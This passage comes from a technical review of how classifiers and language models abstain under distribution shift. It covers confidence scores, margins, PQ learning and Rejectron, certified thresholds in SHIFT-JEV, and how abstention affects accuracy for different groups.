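The predictor also worked better when its two unfamiliar datasets were alike. Examples from one set of trivia questions helped with another that used similar web snippets. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When the test questions all came from one source, the top probability did about as well as the predictor. This would be expected if the main problem is that the same probability corresponds to different accuracy on different sources.

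### Margins between outputs

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on. Even when an image shows something else, the model can assign most of the probability to one of those classes.

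Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, also point out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class but can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Suppose input A has one rival class, with a logit 1 below the top logit, and input B has nine rivals, each with a logit 2 below the top. All other classes have negligible probability. The top probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.45 for B. If every logit is three times as large, they become 0.95 for A and 0.98 for B, and the order reverses. Training sets the scale of the logits for reasons unrelated to ranking inputs by their chance of error, so part of the ranking is arbitrary.

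Liang and colleagues instead use the margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. The margin is 1 for A and 2 for B, and scaling the logits does not change which is larger. Their second version, the geometric margin, first divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector. This turns the logits into distances from the class boundaries in the network's last layer.

An example with four classes of points in a plane illustrates the difference between rules based on the top probability and the geometric margin. The top-probability rules mainly rejected points near the centre, where all four classes meet, and kept some that lay almost on a boundary between two classes. The geometric margin rejected points near any boundary. After small random displacements, most errors lay just across a boundary, and the margin still performed best. Displacements four times as large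 left many errors deep inside the wrong class, and the margin lost its advantage when the system answered most inputs.

Liang and colleagues consider this last case unimportant because nobody would deploy a classifier that performs so poorly. But developers usually judge a classifier on familiar data, and the lymph-node model described earlier performed far better on such data than at a new hospital.

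In their experiments with real images, margins had the clearest advantage when the new data contained unknown classes. They took a classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added photographs of things outside those classes, which it was bound to get wrong. With most scores, a stricter threshold eventually made the error rate rise again, until it was almost as high among the few most confident answers as it was with no abstention. The exceptions were the two margins and a score based on the distance to the nearest familiar examples. That distance score was very sensitive to the number of neighbours it used, and the comparison used the number that had worked best.

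### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Comparing their answers roughly tests whether an input is in the reliable region, since it checks agreement among a few of the rules that fit the data instead of all of them. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) cites a large 2019 comparison in which ensembles stayed calibrated under shift, while recalibrating a single model after training was not enough.

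Disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning only to the extent that its members have learned different rules. In the tank example, every member may learn to rely on brightness, in which case they will all agree about a tank under cloud. Training the members from different starting points does little to prevent this when one rule is much easier to learn than the others. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that, for agents playing a game whose goal had moved, ensemble disagreement and distance-based scores did no better than asking for help at random.

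### Distance from the training data

The scores above are computed from the model's outputs. A distance score instead measures how far an input lies from the training examples, usually in the features that the network computes just before its output. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested whether such a distance provides any information about errors that the top probability doesn't. He trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to identify its 708 errors on 10,000 test images. He measured the distance from each image's features to the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class.

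| Score | AUC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.923 |
| Entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) | 0.923 |
| Distance | 0.822 |
| Top probability and entropy combined | 0.924 |
| All three combined | 0.881 |

Adding the distance made the ranking worse. This may be partly because the combined score came from a regression fitted to 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and partly because the regression was fitted to estimate error probabilities rather than to rank errors. The ShiftGuard experiment used one training run and no shifted data, so it shows that distance is a poor way to find errors on familiar data, but not whether distance helps with unfamiliar inputs, for which people usually propose it.

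Measuring distance from the training data will probably give only limited help, because a model can be right on inputs far from that data, as in the one-number example, and wrong on inputs close to it. Kamath and colleagues' model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% of questions from four of the five other datasets, and 18% from the fifth. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have discarded thousands of right answers. But a later version of SQuAD adds questions that look very similar to the answerable ones but that the passage does not answer, and a model trained on the original version, where every question has an answer, gets all of the new questions wrong.

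Fisch and colleagues state that a shift in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient to predict a change in accuracy. The optimal rule for accepting answers helps explain why. As Ortiz summarises it, *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that this rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how common inputs like the current one are among the model's right answers with how common they are among its wrong ones. An input far from the training data may be rare in both groups, so rarity alone doesn't determine the ratio. The paper's own scores combine distance with logits, and Ortiz reports that they were more robust under covariate shift. This suggests that distance can help when combined with the model's outputs, although Gogulapati's result indicates that the combination needs care.

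Distance also depends on the features used to measure it. A new scanner that gives every image a slight tint could move all of them far from the training data without affecting any diagnosis, while a tumour of a few millilitres might hardly move a scan.

### The token probabilities of language models

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for each possible next token. When a multiple-choice question asks for a single letter, the probability of the letter the model chooses works like a classifier's top probability. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 chat models on more than 21,000 questions from five multiple-choice datasets, phrasing each question in two ways.

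Calibration was poor. Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated, as the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.81. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC of the answer's probability |
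|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5% | 0.713 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 |

This is the best evidence that confidence scores from stronger models rank errors better, but it has exceptions. SOLAR and Yi 34B were more accurate than Llama 3.0 8B, but their scores ranked errors worse. The training method evidently matters as well as the model's capability.

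Ranking also varied by dataset in an earlier version of the study, which tested 14 models. On WinoGrande, where models have to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, average accuracy was an ordinary 59.3% but the AUC was only 0.579. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the questions are built to trick models. In one question, Neil tells Craig that he must look after a child today because one of them did so last time, and the model has to work out which one. The wrong answer to a trick question looks natural, so a model is unlikely to assign it a low probability. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUC of 0.777 on this dataset.

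Imperfect ranking can help a lot when errors are heavily penalised. The researchers gave one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus two for a wrong answer, and used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 out of 100. GPT-4o had fewer errors to avoid, and its score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4.

Training a model for chat seems to damage its calibration. Earlier work found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends this finding to open-ended questions, using a sampling-based measure that treats differently worded answers as the same if they mean the same thing. Plaut concludes that later training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

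For longer answers, the probability of the whole text is a less dependable guide to whether it is correct. *When are likely answers right?* finds that methods that search for the most probable text, such as beam search, often produce answers that are more probable but less accurate. A score that ranks ordinary answers fairly well can therefore fail when a system uses it to choose its answers.

### Asking the model how sure it is

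Many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence. Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and required a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer. With up to 18 frames per video, the stated confidence was close to the accuracy on average. At one confidence threshold, the model answered 63.7% of the questions with an error rate of 9.4%, compared with 23.6% when it answered nearly all of them.

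Ortiz then reduced each video to six frames. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and confidence computed from token probabilities hardly changed either. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

The results only partly support this. At the same threshold, coverage fell to 53.7% while the error rate stayed at about 9%, so stated confidence had dropped on enough of the questions the model would have got wrong to keep the error rate from rising. An unchanged median is also to be expected if six frames are enough to answer most questions. The informative questions are those whose answers appear only in the missing frames, and there may be few of them among the 300.

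### Questions that have no answer

The scores so far are meant to predict whether a model's answer will be wrong. A related task is recognising that no answer would be right because the question leaves out something essential. Kamath and colleagues found that the ability to predict errors does not carry over to this task. When they used their error predictor to flag SQuAD questions with no answer in the passage, it scored 54.0%, barely above the 48.9% from always giving the more common response.

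*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models abstain from answering, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. An answer counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Larger models in the same family did hardly any better than smaller ones.

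Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were made from. In the reasoning models, abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics, the subject in which such models do best. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a problem, the models often invented replacements. Letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. A likely cause is that the usual training rewards correct final answers but doesn't reward saying that a problem has no answer.

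The models' reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A monitor could look for doubt in the reasoning, but it would raise more false alarms, because models trained to question themselves also express doubt about problems they can solve. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

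These results rely on a small language model to judge which answers were abstentions, and it agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates do not describe current systems.

### How accuracy training affects confidence

Developers can also train a language model to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether this works better than withholding answers with low scores. A model that has learned to abstain may make fewer errors simply because it has learned to answer better, so they separate the two effects. At coverage $c$, the error rate among the answers given is

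$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of errors that training corrected, minus the number it introduced, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 30 answers, of which 24 would have been wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects a net 7 of those answers, 9 errors remain and the error rate falls to 13%.

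The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Zhang and colleagues tested four confidence scores:

- the average log-probability of the answer's tokens
- the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread
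- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and has learned from answers marked right or wrong

TruthRL is a training method that rewards a model for right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral. Of the questions on which the model trained with TruthRL abstained, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. When confidence scores were used to choose which questions to withhold, the figure was 59.5% for average log-probability and 84.6% for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was therefore about as selective as training the model to abstain, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

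The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and withheld answers with low scores. With the probe, error rates averaged 1.5 points below TruthRL's at the same coverage and were lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from the one reasoning model among the three, whose error rates were about 5 points lower with the probe. On the other two models, error rates with the probe were slightly higher than TruthRL's on average.

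This experiment also bears on whether stronger models rank their errors better. Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but the AUC did not rise with it. The AUC mostly changed little for the two Qwen models, while for the Llama model the three scores that rely on the model's own outputs often became much worse. Plaut and colleagues compared models that differ in size, data and developer, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after training. Together, the results suggest that ranking tends to be better in more capable models, but that training a model to be more accurate can make its confidence less informative.

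Neither study settles the question for the most capable current models. Plaut and colleagues could not test reasoning models such as o1 because OpenAI did not release their token probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues left larger models and agent tasks to future work. The studies also did not measure how ranking changes as questions become less like the training data.

The probe was the most stable score after accuracy training, because the researchers refitted it to each retrained model. Refitting requires new answers labeled right or wrong. When the questions change instead of the model, those labels may not exist yet, and a probe fitted to the earlier questions can fail in the same way as Kamath and colleagues' error predictor.

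## Declining to answer

A system that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. The classical rule compares the penalty for an error with the penalty for abstaining. Chow studied abstention in character recognition in 1957 and, as Doku (2026) recounts in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, worked out the optimal rule in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and $\alpha$ for an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being wrong has an average penalty of $p$, so the system should answer when $p$ is below $\alpha$ and abstain when it is above. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%.

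The rule depends on an accurate estimate of $p$, and distribution shift can make that estimate wrong. If the system estimates a 5% risk of error on an input but the true risk is 30%, it answers with an average loss of 0.30, three times the loss from abstaining. If the estimated risk is instead 30% and the true risk is 5%, the system abstains and incurs a loss of 0.10 instead of an average of 0.05. A needless abstention never adds more than 0.10 to the loss, while a wrong decision to answer can add up to 0.90. Caution is therefore sensible when the probabilities are in doubt, but a system that always abstains does no useful work and incurs a loss of 0.10 on every input.

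Some methods avoid estimating $p$ on the new data by considering every rule that fits the training labels. Others keep a confidence score but use held-out labels to check how often answers that score above a threshold are wrong.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed a form of learning with abstention that allows any deployment distribution at all. They call it PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. The learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It assumes covariate shift and a well-specified hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$, and it returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, two quantities must be small:

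$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq h^*(x) \text{ and } x \in S], \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

Here $h^*$ is the true rule, $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is the share of all deployment inputs that the system answers wrongly, and $\mathrm{rej}_P$ is the share of training-like inputs on which it abstains. Selective risk instead counts errors as a share of the inputs the system answers. If the system answers 10% of deployment inputs and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is 5%, its selective risk is 50%.

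Users would prefer a limit on abstention over the deployment data, but no method can promise one in general. In the one-number example, half the deployment inputs lie above 1, where an interval learner cannot know the labels. It has to abstain on most of them to avoid errors. What follows from the definition is a limit that loosens as the distributions move apart:

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \leq \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

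The total variation distance TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

A system needs the unlabelled deployment inputs to decide where to abstain, as a variation on an example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows. Suppose the class is all intervals and every training label is negative. The positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, so a system that answered only where the whole version space agrees would abstain on every new input. However, the interval cannot contain a training input, so it fits inside a single gap. If 1,000 deployment inputs fall in 1,000 different gaps, answering "negative" to all of them causes at most one error. If, with the same training data, 300 of them fall in the same gap, answering "negative" there could cause 300 errors, so the system should abstain on those inputs.

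### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rival rules that fit the training data but would change many of the answers in deployment.

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training labels, and let $S$ contain every possible input.
2. Among the rules in the class that match $h$ on every training input, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on the most deployment inputs in $S$.
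3. If $c$ and $h$ disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs, stop and return $h$ and $S$.
4. Otherwise, remove from $S$ every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.

A standard training program can carry out step 2 using an artificial dataset that contains $n+1$ copies of each training input, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each deployment input in $S$, with the opposite label. Getting one training input wrong adds $n+1$ errors, more than the program could avoid on all $n$ deployment inputs, so the rule with the fewest errors matches $h$ on the training data and disagrees with it on as many inputs in $S$ as possible. The rule $c$ resembles the critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, but Rejectron abstains on the inputs where $c$ and $h$ disagree instead of counting them as possible errors.

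In the one-number example, let $h$ label inputs of 0.5 or more positive, and let $\varepsilon$ be 6%. For the interval class, the rival that disagrees with $h$ most labels inputs from just above 0.40 to 1 positive. It disagrees with $h$ between 0.40 and 0.50 and everywhere above 1, which is 55% of deployment inputs, so Rejectron abstains on these. The next rival can disagree only between 0.50 and 0.55, which is 2.5% of inputs and less than $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm stops. It answers 45% of the inputs and gets at most 2.5% of all inputs wrong. For the threshold class, no rival disagrees on more than 5% of inputs, so Rejectron answers everything.

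The proof that errors are rare relies on the true rule being one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs in $S$, the true rule would disagree with it on more than $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never removes a training input, because every rival matches $h$ on all of them, and it is therefore unlikely to remove many new inputs from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

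$$\mathrm{err}_Q \leq 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P \leq \varepsilon^*, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

These bounds are small only with a lot of data. For intervals ($d = 2$) and $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 examples of each kind give an error limit of 26% and an abstention limit of 13%. A million of each reduce these to about 3% and 1.5%. Without shift, error falls roughly as $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can achieve a faster rate than $\sqrt{d/n}$. If even the best rule errs on up to a fraction $\eta$ of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates will both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta$ is 2%.

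One version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary inspects $h$ before choosing the deployment inputs, because Rejectron chooses $S$ afterwards. But with a neural network large enough to fit almost any labelling, Rejectron would abstain almost everywhere, as exact version-space agreement does.

### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simplest form of URejectron, not Rejectron itself. URejectron is a variant that uses no labels to decide where to abstain. The simplest form trains one classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, then abstains on inputs that clearly belong to the deployment data.

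The task was to recognise eight lower-case letters after training on 56,000 handwritten images. Each test set had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. To imitate a spammer, the researchers filled the rest of one set by taking one misclassified image of each letter and making 3,000 copies of it, each with an imperceptible change to one pixel. The rest of the other set was capitals. With a suitable threshold, URejectron made few errors on either set and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain using only training data, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals but 76.8% on the spammer's set. Any method that ignores the deployment data has this weakness, because an adversary who finds one confident error can repeat it indefinitely.

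This is a favourable test for URejectron, since thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to distinguish from ordinary handwriting. A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones may also rely on features irrelevant to the task. In the pneumonia study, a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so URejectron's simplest form might reject every image from a new hospital, including those the model would diagnose correctly.

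### Abstaining at a fixed price

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, returned to Chow's fixed price $\alpha$ but replaced the estimated probability of error with a worst case. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the system abstains on deployment input $x_i$. If the true rule were $g$, the average cost would be

$$L(g, a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_i\,\alpha + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)\}\right].$$

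The method chooses the abstention probabilities that minimise the largest value of $L(g, a)$ over all rules $g$ in the version space. The learner can compute these probabilities without knowing the distributions or the true rule. Since the true rule is in the version space, the learner's actual loss cannot exceed this maximum.

When $\alpha = 0.1$ and the 1,000 inputs lie in separate gaps, abstaining on every input gives an average loss of 0.1, while answering "negative" on every input gives at most 0.001. If 300 of the inputs instead share a gap, answering every input could give an average loss of 0.3. Abstaining on those 300 and answering the rest gives at most 0.031.

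Kalai and Kanade proved that the expected cost is at most

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

In the one-number example, if the training inputs are spread evenly over their two ranges, TV is 0.575. With intervals, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples of each kind, the bound is about 0.063, and all but 0.006 of it comes from the lack of overlap. The second term shrinks roughly as $d/n$, faster than Rejectron's $\sqrt{d/n}$, because the method weighs errors and abstentions on the deployment data directly and does not have to limit abstention on the training distribution. The bound holds on average over repeated samples, but a guarantee that holds with high probability must include an extra term of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$.

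### Accepting or rejecting a whole dataset

In testable learning with distribution shift, the approach of Klivans and colleagues described earlier, the learner either rejects the whole deployment dataset or returns a classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it. The learner is required to accept only when the input distribution has not changed, so it may reject after any change, even a harmless one. A hospital that takes 2% of its scans on a new machine might get no predictions, whereas a PQ learner could abstain on the unfamiliar scans and classify the rest.

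Early algorithms could reject a dataset after a shift much smaller than the permitted error. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) developed versions that accept shifts up to a total variation distance of order $\varepsilon$. These algorithms search for a polynomial in the input features whose average square is much larger on the new data than on the training distribution. Nearly all inputs on which the polynomial takes extreme values are outliers, so the algorithms remove them and search again.

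*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended testable learning to networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions), the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition that keeps averages of polynomials stable. For deeper networks, the running time grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks. The results treat the sizes of the network's weights as constants, so they provide no certificate for the large networks that hospitals use on scans.

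### Which guarantees a computer can deliver

Rejectron and the fixed-price method for classification both call a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, even one with contradictory labels. This problem is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules, so no known program solves every case quickly. Developers can use ordinary neural network training instead, but then the methods' proofs no longer apply.

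Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that a weaker program is enough for PQ learning. Their Slice-and-Dice algorithm first separates the inputs that $h$ calls positive from those it calls negative. Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out deployment inputs while almost never picking training inputs, and abstains on whatever they pick. This requires only reliable learning, in which the program must avoid one kind of error but may make more of the other. They also proved the converse, that any method for PQ learning can be used to do reliable learning.

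The equivalence shows which classes are feasible when the training distribution can be anything. PQ learning is efficient for parities, which are rules that check whether an odd number of chosen yes-or-no features are "yes". An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions, which require all the chosen features to be "yes", would solve the long-open problem of learning DNF formulas (conjunctions joined by "or") from ordinary examples.

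Deciding once for the whole dataset looks much easier than deciding for each input. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that the two tasks are computationally equivalent when the training distribution is arbitrary. If a whole-dataset learner accepts, its classifier can answer every input. If it rejects, its decision has distinguished the old data from the new, and this yields a weak test for individual inputs. Repeating such tests divides the inputs into regions:

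- where the learner accepts, the system uses its classifier
- where nearly all inputs come from the deployment data, the system abstains
- where nearly all inputs come from the training data, the system can give any answer, because few deployment inputs fall there

Testable learning is therefore probably also infeasible for linear separators under arbitrary training distributions. But the same paper shows that PQ learning becomes efficient for linear separators if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before the deployment data arrive.

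Knowing the training distribution also helps. For several classes, Goel and colleagues gave the first PQ algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features $d$. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the time for DNF formulas of size $s$ from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ at a fixed error rate. Its algorithm also removes outliers, but it compares the old and new data separately for inputs the classifier labels positive and inputs it labels negative.

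| Rules | Training inputs | Abstaining input by input | Accepting or rejecting the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Any distribution | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Conjunctions | Any distribution | Probably infeasible | Probably infeasible |
| Linear separators | Any distribution | Probably infeasible without label queries | Probably infeasible without label queries |
| Linear separators | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
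| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no features | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, with stable polynomial averages | PQ learning covers only yes-or-no labels | Polynomial time |

All the feasible entries allow any deployment distribution. In the Gaussian row, the exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks, so the running time is polynomial only for a fixed error rate. Real images and text do not closely follow any of these training distributions, so developers usually set a threshold on a confidence score instead.

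### Thresholds certified on held-out data

*SHIFT-JEV* is a recent system with certified thresholds. It uses small language models to choose among listed options, such as the right department for a customer's request. A logistic regression combines several signs of uncertainty into a risk score, and the system answers when the score is at or below a threshold.

To set the threshold, the developers split a labelled calibration set in half. They use one half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, and the other to test those thresholds in order from strict to permissive. For each threshold, they count the errors among the answers it allows and compute a 90% upper confidence limit on the error rate. The threshold passes if this limit is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. The final choice can miss the target only if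 the first threshold with a true error rate above the target passed by chance, which has a probability of at most 10%.

With 100 answers in the test half, a threshold can pass a 10% error target with at most 5 errors and a 5% target with at most 1, so strict targets need large calibration sets. At a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV found no usable threshold for familiar data in five of six runs. It answered 0% of shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger, and its error rate stayed within the target only because it answered so few.

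The guarantee requires the calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Random samples from one unchanging source satisfy this. SHIFT-JEV therefore certifies a separate threshold for each known source and assigns each input to the source it most resembles. If an input resembles none of them, or if a monitor has raised an alarm about the input stream, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one from familiar data and the other from two datasets that stand in for unknown shifts. A detected shift therefore never loosens the threshold. No guarantee covers a new kind of shift, so the developers measured how often the error rate exceeded the target.

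The experiments used two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each. The table shows the results for a target error rate of 10%. Coverage and selective risk are averages over the datasets, and the "missed" columns count how many of the 27 tests exceeded the target.

| Score and threshold | 0.6B coverage | 0.6B risk | 0.6B missed | 4B coverage | 4B risk | 4B missed |
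|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, one threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every input | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

The learned score made a large difference for the smaller model, but assigning inputs to sources did little, because the stand-in datasets seldom produced a stricter threshold than the familiar data. Using the stricter threshold for every input gave the fewest misses. The developers noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on other shifts. The tests also share many questions, so the figure of 27 overstates the independent evidence.

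SHIFT-JEV becomes more cautious when it detects a shift, but this safeguard fails if it misses the shift. With the correct option removed from the list, every remaining option was wrong, yet SHIFT-JEV abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model. It uses the text of the question to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and removing an option does not change that text.

Extra caution can also fail to reduce errors. In simulated streams that switched to customer requests with many unsupported topics, a system that tightened the smaller model's threshold after an alarm had lower coverage than a simpler system that kept one threshold (5% versus 14%), and more of its streams exceeded the 10% error target (38% versus 20%). Raising the threshold helps only if the answers it removes are wrong at least as often as those it keeps. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold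 rises if and only if this condition holds at every threshold. The condition failed for the ten tissue patches described earlier, where raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed two correct answers and kept a wrong one.

Doku's experiments suggest when to expect such failures. For film ratings, confidence based on the number of past ratings worked well when errors came from having too little data about a user or film. When Doku tested on later ratings, accuracy dropped three times as the confidence threshold rose, as often as with random abstention. With ensemble disagreement or measures of how recent the data were, it dropped only once or twice. These counts are small, but users' tastes change, and even many old ratings are then weak evidence of what a user likes now.

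New labels can restore a certified threshold. SHIFT-JEV retrained the models and used 160 labelled examples from each new source to set thresholds. The smaller model then answered 44.5% of the customer requests with a 4.5% error rate, but on financial news it answered only 1.2% of the inputs and got 40% of those wrong.

### The cases that people receive

Even when abstention keeps errors within the target, someone has to handle the unanswered inputs. At the 10% error target, SHIFT-JEV left two-thirds of shifted inputs unanswered with the smaller model and 40% with the larger. On some data a threshold cannot do much better, because the model is often wrong even when it is most confident. In two datasets with many options, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of answers wrong.

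Chow's fixed penalty for abstaining also simplifies what happens after the model abstains. Suppose an error counts as 1 and a specialist's time adds 0.05 per scan. If the specialist misreads 5% of ordinary scans, the penalty for abstaining on one is 0.10. If the specialist misreads 25% of blurred scans, the penalty is 0.30, and the model should answer when its own chance of error is below 30%. Research on learning to defer, which Doku reviews, therefore models the person's accuracy as well as the machine's. The penalty can also rise during a shift. If a hospital has 1,000 scans a week and the model's coverage falls from 90% to 40%, the number sent to specialists rises from 100 to 600, and patients may wait longer for every diagnosis.

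### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, a model could exploit a feature that usually accompanies the label. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. Jones and colleagues grouped the data by label and accompanying feature, then raised the confidence threshold for answering.

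Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst group, the one with the lowest initial accuracy, fell steadily on a hair-colour recognition task and moved up and down on three others, including the X-rays. It rose steadily only on a language task, where abstaining on half of all inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The worst groups also fared worse than they would have if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread at random across groups.

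This happens when a model makes errors on a group with high confidence. Suppose each prediction has a signed confidence, positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong, and the system abstains when this value is near zero. Suppose also that the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for a majority and at −0.5 for a minority that makes up a tenth of the inputs. Without abstention, the model is right on 84% of the majority and 31% of the minority. If it abstains on values between −1 and 1, its accuracy on the inputs it still answers is 96% for the majority and 18% for the minority. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, so checking only that figure would miss the decline for the minority.

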